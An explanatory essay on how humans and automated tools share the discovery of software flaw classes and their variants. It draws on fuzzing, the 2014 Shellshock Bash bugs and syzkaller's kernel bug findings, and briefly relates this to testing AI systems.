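# People find new classes of failure and automated tools find the variants: the record, the counterexamples and what they imply for AI red-teaming

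## What are a failure class, a variant and an automated search?

Security researchers look for flaws in a computer system by reading and reasoning about it, and by running tools that test it automatically. In several well-known cases, a person was the first to describe a kind of flaw, and automated tools then found many more flaws of that kind. Shellshock (a 2014 flaw in the Bash command shell), the Linux kernel bugs that Google's tool syzkaller finds, and the search for processor leaks after researchers published Spectre in 2018 all more or less fit this pattern.

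The order of discovery matters to anyone with a testing budget, because if tools only find variants of failures that people have already described, more computing power yields more examples of known flaws and no new kinds. Developers of AI systems face a version of this problem in red-teaming, where they try to make a system fail so that they can find its failures before others do. Judging the pattern requires separating three acts that people often confuse: triggering a failure, recognising it as a new kind, and finding its other instances.

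### One mistake in eleven places

Suppose a small chat server receives each message as a number, which gives the length of the text, followed by the text. The server sends the text back as a receipt, copying the number of bytes the client specified. A client that sends "5" and "hello" gets "hello" back. If it sends "500" and "hello", it also gets the next 495 bytes of the server's memory, which may include another user's password.

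That receipt is a *failure*, a run in which the system does something it must not do. The *flaw* is the mistake in the code behind it, here a missing comparison between the number and the text that arrived. Suppose the same programmers wrote ten other parts of the server, for things such as usernames, attachments and profile pictures, and left out the comparison every time. All eleven flaws belong to one *failure class*, a set of flaws that share a cause. In this class, the program uses a length supplied by the sender without checking it. Once someone has described the class, each further flaw in it, in a different place or form, is a *variant*.

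*Recognition* is seeing that a failure belongs to a kind nobody has described, and saying what that kind is. This step is easy to skip. A programmer who spots the leaked password in a log can add the comparison to the receipt code and close the ticket while ten flaws remain in the server.

Tools that detect failures leave most of this step undone. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses. Its entry on the use of freed memory, *CWE-416*, notes that detection tools report the error condition and not the original mistake behind it. Even counting flaws from crashes is difficult. *Orion* (Bazalii and Fleischer, 2025) notes that a crash can happen far from the faulty line, and that a single forgotten assignment can show up as two different-looking memory errors.

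The class in the chat server is real. MITRE's *CWE-130* describes it as the mishandling of a length field that does not match the data. The entry lists 25 examples, including a chat client that mishandled a comment in a JPEG image, a PDF viewer, and a client for the Subversion version-control system that relied on the length field of an address. Another is Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw that exposed the memory of web servers, including private keys. The entry dates from 2006, so Heartbleed was a variant of a class that had been in a public catalogue for about eight years.

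### How a fuzzer searches

In most of these cases, the automated search is fuzzing. A *fuzzer* runs a program on many generated inputs and watches for failures. The first fuzzers, in the early 1990s, fed programs random data. Most modern ones are *coverage-guided*, meaning they record which parts of the code each input reaches, then keep and mutate the inputs that reach code that no earlier input reached.

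To fuzz the chat server, a person first picks a target, such as the function that reads a message and builds the receipt. The *attack surface*, the parts of the system that receive input an attacker can control, usually guides this choice. The fuzzer then needs a *harness*, a short piece of code that passes bytes from the fuzzer to the target in the form the target expects. It also needs a *seed*, a valid example input to start from, such as "5, hello". The fuzzer alters the seed by flipping a bit, inserting a byte or splicing two inputs together, and runs the target on the result. If the altered input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it for later mutations; otherwise, it usually drops it. The fuzzer then repeats the process.

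A toy example from the manual of LLVM's *libFuzzer*, a widely used fuzzer, shows why keeping these inputs helps so much. The target crashes only on an input that begins with the three characters "HI!", and it checks them one at a time. A byte has 256 possible values, so a blind generator of three-byte strings succeeds about once in 256³, or 16.8 million, tries. With coverage guidance, an input that starts with "H" passes the first check and reaches a new line of code, so the fuzzer saves it and works on the second character from there. In the ideal case each character takes about 256 tries, for a total of 3 × 256 = 768. In general, the number of tries for n characters falls from 256ⁿ to 256n. Dmitry Vyukov, the engineer behind syzkaller, described this effect at a 2016 conference, saying that coverage guidance "turns exponential problem into linear" (Vyukov (2016), in *Syzkaller*). The run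 printed in the manual took longer than the ideal because many mutations hit the wrong byte. It logged new code at inputs 144, 157, 1,345 and 1,696, and reached "HI!" some time after input 1,832.

The fuzzer saves work only when the program checks its input in small steps. Every wrong checksum fails in the same way, so a near miss doesn't help guide the search. The documentation of Google's *american fuzzy lop* (AFL), another influential fuzzer, advises users to comment out such checks before testing, so a person removes an obstacle that the search could not get past.

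The *oracle*, the rule for deciding whether the outcome of a test is a failure, is the part of the loop that matters most for the question of who finds what. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), a survey, ties the oracle to "a specific security policy", so somebody has to have a policy in mind. AFL's default oracle is crude. It counts a run as a failure if the process dies from a fatal signal or takes too long. In the chat server example, mutation quickly turns "5, hello" into "200, hello". The server copies 195 bytes too many, sends them off and carries on, because reading a little past the end of a message often doesn't cause a crash. AFL has triggered the failure but doesn't count it as one.

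A *sanitizer* is instrumentation that turns a silent memory error into a visible report, for instance by stopping the program as soon as it reads outside the memory that belongs to the message. Other silent failures need other rules. AFL's documentation suggests making the program abort when two arithmetic libraries give different answers to the same input, or when a compression library fails to reproduce the file it compressed. A person has to think of each rule, though writing it down usually takes little time.

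People have traditionally supplied the target, harness, seed and oracle. Bazalii and Fleischer wrote that only running the fuzzer was substantially automated, and Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Human in the Loop for Fuzz Testing*, found that most fuzzing frameworks use experts to set things up and sort the results. But these parts don't have to come from people. Language models now write seeds and harnesses, and Bazalii and Fleischer's own system, Orion, uses them to choose targets, build harnesses, analyse crashes and propose patches. On three code libraries, Orion cut human effort by a factor of 46 to 204, depending on the stage, and it found two unknown vulnerabilities in one of them. However, it chooses targets by how likely they are to contain bugs that a sanitizer can detect. People had already described those kinds of bug and built detectors for them, so Orion automates much of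 the labour but leaves open the question of who recognises a new class.

### The sequence in four steps

The claimed order runs as follows.

1. People recognise a failure class.
2. They encode it in a seed, a harness or an oracle.
3. The tool finds variants.
4. The fix covers either single instances or the whole class.

In the chat server, encoding could mean a seed message whose number overstates its text, a new harness for each of the ten other parts, or an oracle under which no receipt may be longer than the text it answers. A person can also skip fuzzing and write a query over the source code. GitHub's *About CodeQL* describes a tool of this sort, with which a researcher turns one known vulnerability into a search pattern and runs it across many projects. (GitHub calls the known vulnerability a "seed", which is a different thing from a fuzzer's seed input.)

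The evidence for the fourth step is unusually concrete because it comes from real attacks. In *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, Maddie Stone (2021) of Project Zero, a Google team that studies vulnerabilities, reviewed that year's zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploited before a fix existed. Stone distinguishes a correct patch, which fully fixes the reported flaw, from a comprehensive one, which covers all its variants. Vendors often achieved neither and blocked only the path used in the demonstration exploit. Six of the 24 zero-days detected in 2020 were closely related to publicly known flaws. Stone (2022) found that at least nine of the 18 zero-days in the first half of 2022 were variants of previously patched flaws.

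One example from the 2020 review is a family of flaws in JScript, the old scripting engine in Internet Explorer. JScript's garbage collector, which frees memory that the program no longer needs, sometimes lost track of a variable, and the program went on using memory that the collector had freed. Attackers exploited four flaws of this type in two years. Microsoft's patch for one of them did not stop the demonstration exploit for that flaw, and a later variant differed from that flaw by little more than the name of the function that triggered it.

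These counts cover only detected attacks, so they don't give a rate for flaws in general. They also suggest that tools matter less in the third step, since an attacker hardly needs an automated search to find a new exploit when it takes a change of only one or two lines. Once a class has been described, its variants become easier to find, with or without tools.

### What would count against it

The claim that people find new classes of failure first and tools then find the variants can mean that this order always holds or that it usually does. One good counterexample is enough to refute "always", but showing "usually" requires a count of cases, not just a few famous ones.

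A strong counterexample is an automated search that reports a failure from a class nobody had described, using an oracle that wasn't written for that class. An unexpected crash isn't enough, because fuzzers produce them constantly and a crash nobody predicted can still belong to a well-known class.

Suppose nobody had ever described the flaw of trusting the length a sender states. An engineer adds the rule that no receipt may exceed its text, and the fuzzer finds the leak. The engineer must have suspected this kind of flaw before the fuzzer found it, or they would not have written the rule. Now suppose the only rule is that the server must not crash, and a mangled profile picture crashes it. The search has passed the test, because it reported a kind of failure nobody had in mind. Someone must still examine the crash and work out that the length field was to blame. Passing the test therefore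 shows that a tool can trigger a new kind of failure before anyone recognises it, but leaves open whether a machine can do the recognising. For that, the tool would have to describe the shared cause well enough to lead to the other ten flaws.

The test is harder to apply to broad oracles. Someone who compares two arithmetic libraries expects disagreements but may not know what could cause them. It seems fair to count an oracle as "not written for that kind" if its author could not have named the kind in advance. Replying to every counterexample that a person chose the target is a bad defense of the claim. Choosing a target doesn't identify what is wrong with it, and since a person nearly always chooses the target, counting that as recognition would mean no evidence could ever go against the claim.

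### How finely to cut classes

Whether a search has found a new class also depends on where one class ends and the next begins. In 2023 Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher at Google, used a fuzzer to find Zenbleed, a flaw in certain AMD processors. The disclosure published by Openwall (2023) calls it "a use-after-free in AMD Zen2 processors". Use-after-free is the usual name for the use of freed memory, an already known kind of failure, so it is debatable whether Zenbleed is a new one.

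| If the class is | then Zenbleed is |
|---|---|
| memory error | one more variant of a very old class |
| use of freed memory | a variant of a class in MITRE's catalogue since 2006 |
| use of freed memory in a CPU register file (the processor's internal store of working values) | arguably the first of its class, and a fuzzer found it |

The facts are the same in every row. In *Zenbleed*, Ormandy plays on the oddity of a use-after-free in a processor, first remarking that a processor cannot have one and then showing one.

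Official catalogues do not settle how broad a class should be, because they use several levels of detail. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* sorts weaknesses into four levels, from "pillar" through "class" and "base" down to "variant", according to how many details the description specifies, such as the behaviour, resource or technology. (MITRE's "variant" is thus a narrow type of weakness, whereas a variant here is a single further flaw.) MITRE puts use of freed memory at the lowest level, but notes that it typically results from an earlier mistake, such as two threads interfering with each other or confusion about which part of a program should free the memory, so anyone who requires a class to have a shared cause could split it into several. Stone's JScript "bug class" is narrower still. It covers one type of variable that one garbage collector failed to track in one scripting engine.

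Someone defending the claim that people find classes and tools find variants can define classes so broadly that every machine discovery counts as a variant, while a critic can define them so narrowly that new classes appear everywhere. To prevent this, the level of detail should be fixed before looking at who found what. MITRE's "base" level is usable because its descriptions are detailed enough to suggest specific methods of detection and prevention. By this standard, a failure belongs to a known class if a competent person could have learned how to look for it from the existing description. "Memory error" is too vague for almost any failure to meet that test, but "the program trusts a length that the sender supplies" is specific enough to cover all eleven flaws in the chat server.

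## What did people find in Shellshock, and what did the fuzzer add?

Shellshock began as one flaw in Bash, the program that runs typed commands and scripts on many Linux and Apple machines. Two weeks after its discovery, there were six known flaws. A person found the first by guessing how Bash worked, and a fuzzer found the last two, one of which was about as bad as the original.

### How a cookie became a command

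When one program starts another, it can pass along *environment variables*, which are entries of the form name=value. Most hold settings, such as the user's language. Bash also used them to pass on functions, which are named groups of commands. If a user "exported" a function, any copy of Bash started from the current one would have it too. Environment variables hold only text, so the first copy wrote the function out as text and the new copy turned it back into a function when it started.

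The second copy of Bash treated a variable as a function if its value began with `() {`, whatever the variable's name. Zalewski's blog post *Quick notes about the bash bug, its impact, and the fixes* (2014) gives the example of a variable called `foo` with the value `() { echo "hi mom"; }`. To import it, Bash replaced the equals sign between the name and the value with a space, which gave `foo () { echo "hi mom"; }`, and then ran that line as if a user had typed it. Chazelas (2014), in *Shellshock timeline*, traced this code to August 1989 and called it "very simple".

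But a line can hold more than one command, as in the value `() { ignored; }; /bin/id` from *Bash gets shellshocked* (Edge, 2014). Bash defined the function, continued past the semicolon, and ran `/bin/id`, a harmless program that prints the current user's identity. An attacker could put any other command there.

This mattered because untrusted users could set environment variables through CGI, an old convention by which web servers run other programs. Under CGI, the server copies parts of each request into environment variables. The text of a cookie, for instance, goes into `HTTP_COOKIE`, so anyone who can send a request can choose that value. Web applications written in languages other than Bash could be vulnerable too. On most Linux systems of the time, the standard shell, `/bin/sh`, was a link to Bash, so a PHP or Python application could start Bash just by asking the system to run a command.

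### A guess about the simplest way

Stéphane Chazelas found the flaw on 12 September 2014 without reading Bash's code or seeing an attack. In July he had reported a different flaw, in the language handling of glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. Under some conditions, the glibc flaw let users of a git server, which stores source code, run commands they weren't allowed to run. The attack needed SSH, the remote-login program, to accept any environment variable whose name began with `LC_`, the prefix for language settings, which it commonly did. The attack also relied on two behaviours of Bash that Chazelas considered dangerous.

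He wondered whether Bash had more problems in that setting, and vaguely remembered that it exported functions through environment variables. *how was the shellshock bash vulnerability found* (2014), his account of the discovery, says that he nearly dropped the idea because the worst attack he could see was redefining a command whose name began with `LC_`, and no such commands exist. Then he thought about how Bash read the functions back in. In *Stéphane Chazelas* (2014), a reply to someone asking how he found the flaw, he wrote that he suspected "the very simplest way, in which case that was a big security hole".

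He tested this with three short commands. The first printed an exported function and showed that the parentheses were in the variable's value, not in its name as he had remembered. In the second, he hid a command in a variable's name, and Bash ran it. In the third, he put the command in the value, after the function body, and Bash ran that too. The third result was by far the worst, because it meant that a command could be hidden in any variable.

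Chazelas thus had the kind of flaw in mind before he triggered an instance of it. The July flaw had already led him to think about shells reading variables that a stranger can set.

### Six flaws in two weeks

Chazelas reported the flaw the same day to Chet Ramey, Bash's maintainer, and to the security teams of several Linux distributors. They kept it secret until 24 September so that patches would be ready. Ramey's patch made Bash accept only a single function definition, so it no longer ran commands that came after the definition. But Bash still passed any value beginning with `() {` to its *parser*, the code that works out the structure of a command.

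Two and a half hours after the announcement, Florian Weimer of Red Hat, a Linux distributor, warned that the patch left the parser open to attack from the network. Bugs in such a large component, Weimer (2014), in *CVE-2014-6271*, wrote, "could cause another critical issue". (A CVE number identifies an entry in a public list of vulnerabilities, and this one is the original flaw.)

Tavis Ormandy, who later found Zenbleed, posted such a bug on Red Hat's tracker that evening. His input was a malformed function ending in `>`, which tells a shell to write output to a file. Ramey (2014), in *CVE-2014-7169 vs CVE-2014-6271*, explained that the parser reported an error but left a stray character in its buffer. Bash then used the next word it received as the file's name, even though that word came from a trusted command. Given the command `echo date`, a patched Bash ran `date` and saved the result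 in a file called `echo`. Ormandy thought this was close to letting an attacker run anything. Zalewski (2014), in *CVE-2014-6271*, reported that he and Ormandy had spent "a fair amount of time" looking for a more immediate danger and had found none.

Todd Sabin and Weimer independently reported memory errors in the parser over the next day. MITRE's *Non-upstream patches for bash* (2014) traces one to an array with room for only ten entries and the other to an off-by-one limit on nested loops. Weimer wrote that the loop error was visible only with a sanitizer, in a message that Sidhpurwala forwarded to a public mailing list (*Non-upstream patches for bash*, 2014). Zalewski's two finds followed on 26 September.

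| Flaw | Who found it | How | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2014-6271 | Chazelas | guessed at the mechanism, then ran three short tests | runs any command |
| CVE-2014-7169 | Ormandy | tested the patched version; method not stated | misdirects a trusted command |
| CVE-2014-7186 and CVE-2014-7187 | Weimer and Sabin, independently | "internal analysis" at Red Hat; Sabin's method not stated | a crash, and a memory error that needs a sanitizer to show |
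| CVE-2014-6277 | Zalewski | fuzzing with AFL | makes Bash use a memory address the attacker supplies |
| CVE-2014-6278 | Zalewski | fuzzing with AFL | runs any command |

The middle rows are weak evidence about people and tools, because Ormandy, Weimer or Sabin may have used some automation. The case for "people first, tools second" therefore depends on the first row and the last two.

### What the fuzzer had to work with

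Michal Zalewski ran AFL, his coverage-guided fuzzer, without modifying it. He added a small harness that put each generated input into an environment variable and then started Bash. The seed was one minimal valid function, `() { foo() { foo; }; >bar; }`. Its first four characters are the ones Bash looked for, so the search started from an input that already passed that test. AFL mostly kept those characters, because changing them lost coverage, and produced about 1,000 distinct test cases by varying the rest.

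A fuzzer that checked only for crashes could have missed several of these flaws. *Healing the bash fork* (Zalewski, 2014) lists a crash, a new file and a new child process as signs of failure. The seed contains `>bar`, which creates a file when executed, so an input that got Bash to execute part of a function could leave a file behind.

Zalewski (2014), in *the other bash RCEs (CVE-2014-6277 and CVE-2014-6278)*, says the fuzzer ran for "a couple of hours on a single core". It found two new flaws and three of the four that people had already reported. In the first new flaw, Bash used a pointer (a stored memory address) that it had never set, and an attacker could control the bytes it contained. Zalewski's demonstration made Bash try to read from address 0x41414141, which is the text "AAAA". Turning this flaw into a working attack would have taken further effort, but the second could be exploited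 directly. An attacker could put a command in a cookie, and a machine using Bash 4.2 or 4.3 with only the first official patches would run it.

The fuzzer's contribution was large. Before 26 September, people worried about the parser because of one odd bug with limited uses and two memory errors that were probably harmless. Then the fuzzer found a second Shellshock, nearly as easy to use as the first. According to Edge, the additional parser bugs led Ramey to adopt a broader fix.

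The fuzzer supplied the input, but people had to work out why it triggered a flaw. When Zalewski published the second flaw, he admitted he was not entirely sure why it worked. He could still recognize the type of bug at once, because people had been saying for two days that the parser would contain bugs like it.

### The class that people recognised twice

*Shellshock* (Wheeler, 2014), a detailed history of the case, separates two stages of understanding. People first saw that an attacker could add commands after a function definition and that Bash would run them. They later saw that the mistake was passing ordinary variables to the parser at all. Ramey's original patch completely fixed the problem as first understood, but Bash still passed ordinary variables to a parser that nobody had built to withstand attack.

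The wider description also covers programming errors that look unrelated in the code, such as a stray character in a buffer, an array that is too small and an uninitialized pointer. They belong together because the same untrusted text could reach all of them.

It is less clear whether either description was new. Zalewski asked on the mailing list what class of bug Shellshock was, and Weimer (2014), in *Thoughts on Shellshock and beyond*, answered that there were two bugs. One was running untrusted input as code, which Weimer called "a relatively common issue". The other was that this piece of code should never have been exposed to the network. The first counts as a variant of a familiar class if the test is whether an existing description would have told a competent person how to look. But nobody had pointed out that environment variables were an attack surface of Bash, and hardly anyone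 had thought of them that way.

Weimer pointed out the wider problem, that the parser was exposed, the day after the original report and eleven days before the public heard of the flaw. He also suggested remedies, including a special prefix for variables that hold functions. Zalewski had said roughly, on the mailing list, that people saw only the narrow problem, patched it, and learned about the wider one from the bugs that followed. Chazelas (2014) corrected him in *Thoughts on Shellshock and beyond*.

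Others in the private discussion objected that such a change could break existing scripts, would take a long time to get right and was too radical for a patch release. Some reviewed the parser and found no compelling reason to think the narrow fix was insufficient. Everyone also feared a leak, partly because Chazelas had put working attack code in the subject line of his email. They chose to fix the obvious problem first and harden Bash later, which Chazelas called "a rushed bad decision".

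Weimer had described the wider class about two weeks before AFL produced its examples, so the fuzzer can't be credited with discovering it. AFL's examples did show that postponing the broader fix had been a mistake.

### Closing the class without repairing the parser

Weimer posted his patch on 25 September, less than a day after the announcement. The old code checked only a variable's value, but the patch also checked its name and imported a function only if the name began with `BASH_FUNC_` and ended with `()`. Ramey's official version, released on 27 September, changed the ending to `%%`.

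With this patch, a malicious cookie still arrives in `HTTP_COOKIE` and can begin with `() {`. But the variable's name fails the test, so Bash stores the value as plain text without passing it to the parser. The attacker cannot change the name, because the web server picks it. Wheeler adds that someone who could set any variable to any value would control the program anyway, for example through `PATH`, which lists where a shell looks for programs.

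The patch therefore worked against bugs that nobody had found yet. Weimer posted it a day before Zalewski reported his two finds, and it blocked both. The bugs were still in the parser, however. On 1 October, Böck's *more bash parser bugs (CVE-2014-6277, CVE-2014-6278)* (2014) showed that both still worked on a fully patched Bash if someone typed the code in directly or used a variable with the special name. Ramey fixed the remaining four flaws one by one between 1 and 5 October, when they no longer gave an attacker a known way in. Red Hat's *CVE-2014-6277 bash* (2014) makes the same claim for "function parser bugs which may be discovered in the future".

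Ramey nonetheless argued for both adding the prefix and fixing the parser. If attackers found a way to set variable names remotely, they could easily match the new prefix, and every unfixed parser bug would be exposed again. The protection also depends on how other programs name their variables, which Bash's maintainer doesn't control. The Unix-like systems NetBSD and FreeBSD went further and turned off function imports by default.

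Fixing the whole class broke some existing uses that the narrow fixes left alone. Chazelas complained that the hurried version restricted which functions people could export. For example, he could no longer export a function named after the program `/bin/rm`, which he had used as a debugging aid. The prospect of such losses had made people hesitate during the two weeks when the bug was kept secret.

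### Could a fuzzer have found it first?

Zalewski wrote that manual audits and fuzzing "would have had a good likelihood of spotting the bash ...". His own AFL run, which found three of the four earlier flaws, is the best evidence for this. He did not say which three, but the run probably missed the nested-loop error, which needs a sanitizer to detect. If so, AFL found the original Shellshock flaw again within hours.

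For that rerun, though, Zalewski already knew from Chazelas's report that values beginning with `() {` were special, and he built the seed and the harness around that fact. Fuzzing Bash in the more obvious way, by feeding it scripts, would have revealed little about this flaw, because a script is supposed to run commands and create files. Wheeler also quotes Crispin Cowan, a security researcher, who considered command injection "*much* harder" to detect than memory corruption.

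Even so, a tester could have chosen the right setup without suspecting the flaw. They only needed to think that the value of an unrelated variable should never make Bash create a file, and then put random text in a variable to check. Shellshock is therefore weak evidence that a fuzzer couldn't have found the flaw first. Zalewski's own explanation was simpler: "With no convincing reason to study or test the code, nobody did." In *Thoughts on Shellshock and beyond* (2014), he compared auditing Bash to auditing `/bin/uname`, a small program that prints the name of the system.

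The same inattention kept people from finding the bug by hand for 25 years. Brian Fox, who wrote the feature, described the `() {` rule in a public post in September 1989. Zalewski and Wheeler had both used Bash heavily, but neither knew that it could export functions. Zalewski thought that someone with a background in Unix security could have worked out the problem just by reading a book that mentioned the feature. Wheeler thinks somebody would probably have noticed it much sooner if the developers had listed every way in which Bash processes environment variables at startup. Making that list would have taken less work than an audit or a fuzzing run.

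## What must people supply before syzkaller finds kernel bugs?

Wheeler thought that a list of every way Bash processes environment variables would have exposed Shellshock much sooner. Syzkaller, Google's fuzzer for the Linux kernel, depends on a similar list. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and other programs use its services, such as opening a file or sending data over a network, through *system calls*. People have written thousands of descriptions of these calls, and syzkaller generates its tests from them.

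The search for kernel bugs with syzkaller did not start with a single incident, as the hunt for Bash bugs did in September 2014. When syzkaller appeared in 2015, programmers had known for decades about the main kinds of bug it finds, such as the use of freed memory or two threads changing the same data at once. The case therefore can't show people recognising a new class just before a tool finds its variants. But it shows in unusual detail what else a fuzzer needs to find variants of old classes, and how long it misses them when those needs aren't met.

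### What a description contains

To read a file, a program first has to open it. The kernel answers with a number, called a file descriptor, which the program uses to refer to the file from then on. In syzkaller's *syscall descriptions*, the next step takes one line:

`read(fd fd, buf buffer[out], count len[buf]) len[buf]`

The first argument to `read` must be a file descriptor. The second is a block of memory for the kernel to fill, and the third is the length of that block. The description of `open` gives a file descriptor as its result, so syzkaller can call `open` first and pass the result to `read`.

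Files are the easy case. Programs reach much of the kernel through a few general-purpose calls, such as `ioctl`, which controls devices. An `ioctl` takes a command number and a pointer to data whose layout depends on the command. *KernelGPT* (Yang, Zhao and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of the device mapper, a driver that presents physical disks as virtual ones. To list its devices, a program has to open `/dev/mapper/control`, send command number 3241737474, and point to a structure with the right fields in the right order. Linux has a little over 360 system calls, but syzkaller's descriptions contain more than 4,400 specialised versions of them, according to the documentation of SyzGPT, a 2025 research tool built on syzkaller.

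According to *SyzSpec* (Hao, Pu and colleagues, 2025), a wrong description does less harm than a missing one. If someone specifies the wrong range for a number, the resulting inputs reach no new code and the fuzzer stops favouring them. But if nobody has specified that a field must point to a second block of memory of a certain size, random generation will almost never produce a valid input.

Some parts of the kernel also need set-up that no single call can perform. For these, people write what *SyzParam* (2025) calls pseudo-syscalls, which syzkaller uses like ordinary calls. KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, has required a larger effort of this kind, because random instructions easily break a virtual machine before the fuzzer has tested anything interesting. *Syzbot BoF* (Nogikh, Potapenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a fixed library that runs inside the virtual machine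 and interprets commands from the fuzzer. The fuzzer mutates the commands' parameters, while the logic stays valid.

### From a sequence of calls to a bug report

Syzkaller turns the descriptions into short programs, each a sequence of system calls with arguments filled in. It runs them on a kernel in a virtual machine and, like AFL, keeps and mutates the ones that reach new code.

Much of the oracle comes from sanitizers, each of which checks for kinds of error that people had already described. KASAN reports uses of freed memory and accesses outside an object's memory. KMSAN reports uses of values that the kernel never set. KCSAN reports data races, in which two threads access the same data at the same time without coordination. UBSAN reports operations whose result C does not define, such as some out-of-range array accesses, and a separate detector looks for memory leaks. Kernel developers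 also write warnings into the code that fire when the kernel enters a state they think it should never reach.

After a crash, syzkaller tries to produce a *reproducer*, a short program that triggers the bug again, and it can convert the sequence of calls into an ordinary C program. *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025) notes that reproducers vary in reliability, especially for races. When Hao and colleagues fuzzed a new kernel for a month, they found 86 previously unknown crashes. Only 23 had a C reproducer and six had one only in syzkaller's own format. The other 57 had none, so a developer has to work out the mistake from the crash report alone.

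Syzbot runs syzkaller continuously, keeps the kernel and the fuzzer up to date, shares test programs between many copies of syzkaller, and emails its findings to kernel developers. *Syzbot* (Nogikh, 2023) dates its first reports to 2017. Nogikh, Potapenko and colleagues put the total at more than 13,500 bugs by December 2025, and *LLM-Assisted Fuzzing with Syzkaller* (Nogikh and Wang, 2026), an abstract for an October 2026 conference, gives over 14,000 findings. Some of these are the same mistake reported more than once.

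### When could the fuzzer first have found each bug?

*SyzRetrospector* (Bursey, Amiri Sani and Qian, 2024) investigated what people had to supply before syzbot could find 559 kernel bugs. For each bug, Bursey and colleagues rebuilt old versions of the kernel, the fuzzer and the descriptions, and searched for the earliest combination that could trigger it. They then rolled back one component at a time to see which change had made the bug possible to trigger. A later version of the study extended the sample to 695 bugs.

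In the study, a bug is *hidden* for as long as syzbot could not have found it. In both versions, 68% of the bugs were hidden for part of their lives. In the first version, the average bug was hidden for 331 days, and syzbot then took another 74 days to find it. The later version reports medians and percentiles instead, which suit the data better because a few bugs had very long delays. The median bug was hidden for 100 days, and a quarter were hidden for more than 531 days. Once syzbot could find a bug, it typically did so within about two weeks. These figures leave out any time before July 2017, when syzbot reported its first bug.

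| What made the bug findable | Share of 695 bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, as it was never hidden | 31.5% | a race that syzbot found 13 days after the faulty code arrived |
| A change to the kernel's own code | 23.3% | a new warning that exposed a silent USB error |
| A new or updated description | 20.6% | support for the nilfs file system |
| The fix for another bug that was in the way | 13.8% | a KVM error that kept crashing the test first |
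| A change to syzkaller itself | 10.5% | a ready-made virtual network for testing WireGuard, a VPN |
| A new or improved sanitizer | 0.3% | only two bugs in the sample |

The nilfs bug is the clearest example of a bug that went unfound because a description was missing. The file system failed to release some memory after deleting an object. The mistake entered the kernel in August 2014, but for syzbot's first three years nobody had written a description of nilfs for the fuzzer. On 20 September 2020 contributors added descriptions for nilfs and 19 other file systems to syzkaller, and syzbot found the leak 57 days later. An attacker wouldn't have needed a syzkaller description and could have used the flaw at any point in those six years.

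More computing power shortens only the second delay, so extra machines in 2019 would not have helped syzkaller find the nilfs leak. When Bursey and colleagues raised the number of virtual machines for one copy of syzkaller from five to 20, the time it took to find three quarters of a set of bugs fell from 44 hours to 12. With 30 machines the time rose again, probably because the host computer was overloaded. The researchers also found no useful correlation between how long a bug was hidden and how long syzbot then took to find it.

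Nogikh (2025) warned in *syzbot ci* that a shallow bug in a new kernel version can also waste machine time by stalling the fuzzing of all the code behind it. Google therefore began testing some proposed changes before developers merge them. According to Nogikh, this service reported 105 findings between August and early December 2025.

### The last missing piece

The study attributes each bug only to the last thing that was missing, so the percentages in the table understate the contribution of tools that were already in place. Syzbot needed both a description of nilfs and a leak detector to find the nilfs bug, but the detector was already there, so the study attributes the bug entirely to the description. This method understates the role of sanitizers most. They helped to find 42% of the bugs in the sample but account for only 0.3% of the table. The sanitizer KASAN was added to the kernel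 in 2015, before syzbot existed, and its developers have mostly made small fixes since 2019.

KMSAN shows more clearly what a new oracle adds, because it arrived when syzbot was already mature. Bursey and colleagues studied eight bugs that syzbot found around that time and traced the discovery of four to the commit that added KMSAN. In those four cases, syzbot could already run the faulty code but had no rule for counting the result as a failure. Of the kernel evidence, this comes closest to people encoding a class of failure and a tool then finding its variants. But the class was new only to the fuzzer, since programmers had been making and fixing the mistake KMSAN detects for decades, and eight bugs are a small sample.

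A description of nilfs covers how to use the file system, not what might be wrong with it, and whoever wrote it had not recognised any failure. So the 20.6% is good evidence that fuzzers need people's knowledge of an interface, but it is little evidence about whether people must be the first to see a new kind of flaw.

The largest limit on this evidence is that 37% of the bugs became findable through other changes to the kernel or the fix for a blocking bug. Many of these changes didn't depend on anyone understanding the hidden flaw. For example, a driver for Thrustmaster joysticks kept a pointer to memory that the kernel had already freed. The pointer usually landed inside valid memory, so KASAN didn't report the bug. Then a developer changed how Btrfs, a file system, compresses small pieces of data. After that change, the stale pointer could land outside valid memory, and syzbot reported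 the bug.

Not every case in that 37% was an accident, though. Since 2015, another USB driver had been sending some requests in a direction the device didn't expect, and these requests simply failed. In May 2021 a developer added a warning for mismatched directions, and syzbot found the bug two days later. The developer had described a kind of failure and written a rule for it, as people who write sanitizers do on a larger scale. The study puts this warning and the Btrfs change in the same category without counting them separately, so the share of pure accidents is less than 37%, by an unknown amount.

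The measurements look fairly sound. Bursey and colleagues checked 50 of the 695 results by hand and found 45 correct. But they dropped about half of the 1,407 bugs they started with, mostly because they couldn't reproduce them quickly enough, so races that depend on exact timing are under-represented.

The sample also contains only bugs that syzbot eventually found. The researchers therefore examined 30 recent CVE entries as well and found that syzbot could not have reached 13 of them. In the first version of the study, they attributed seven of the 13 to missing descriptions. Some gaps were tiny. For one flaw in a networking module, syzkaller had the right call but was missing one flag from its possible arguments.

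### Who writes the descriptions now

Writing descriptions is slow and requires people who know both the fuzzer and the relevant part of the kernel, and the descriptions go out of date. Of the bugs that a description change revealed, 42% needed an update to an old description rather than a new one. Bursey and colleagues found that work on descriptions had slowed since 2021. Meanwhile, the share of bugs that were never hidden rose from 28% of those found in 2020 to 53% in 2023. This could mean that syzbot has caught up with much of the backlog it can reach, or that people are opening fewer neglected parts of the kernel to the fuzzer, so fewer old bugs are found. Bursey and colleagues suspect both.

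By December 2025 syzkaller had merged a description that GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, had written for a driver and in which a person had changed one word. The project's documentation still listed all its descriptions as written by hand.

KernelGPT generated that description. It gives a language model the source code of the function that handles a driver's calls, and the model identifies the command numbers the function accepts. If the function passes the work to another, the model names the second function and KernelGPT fetches its code for the next round. The model then works out the layout of the data and which calls depend on others. Syzkaller's own tools check the description, and the model uses any error messages to repair it.

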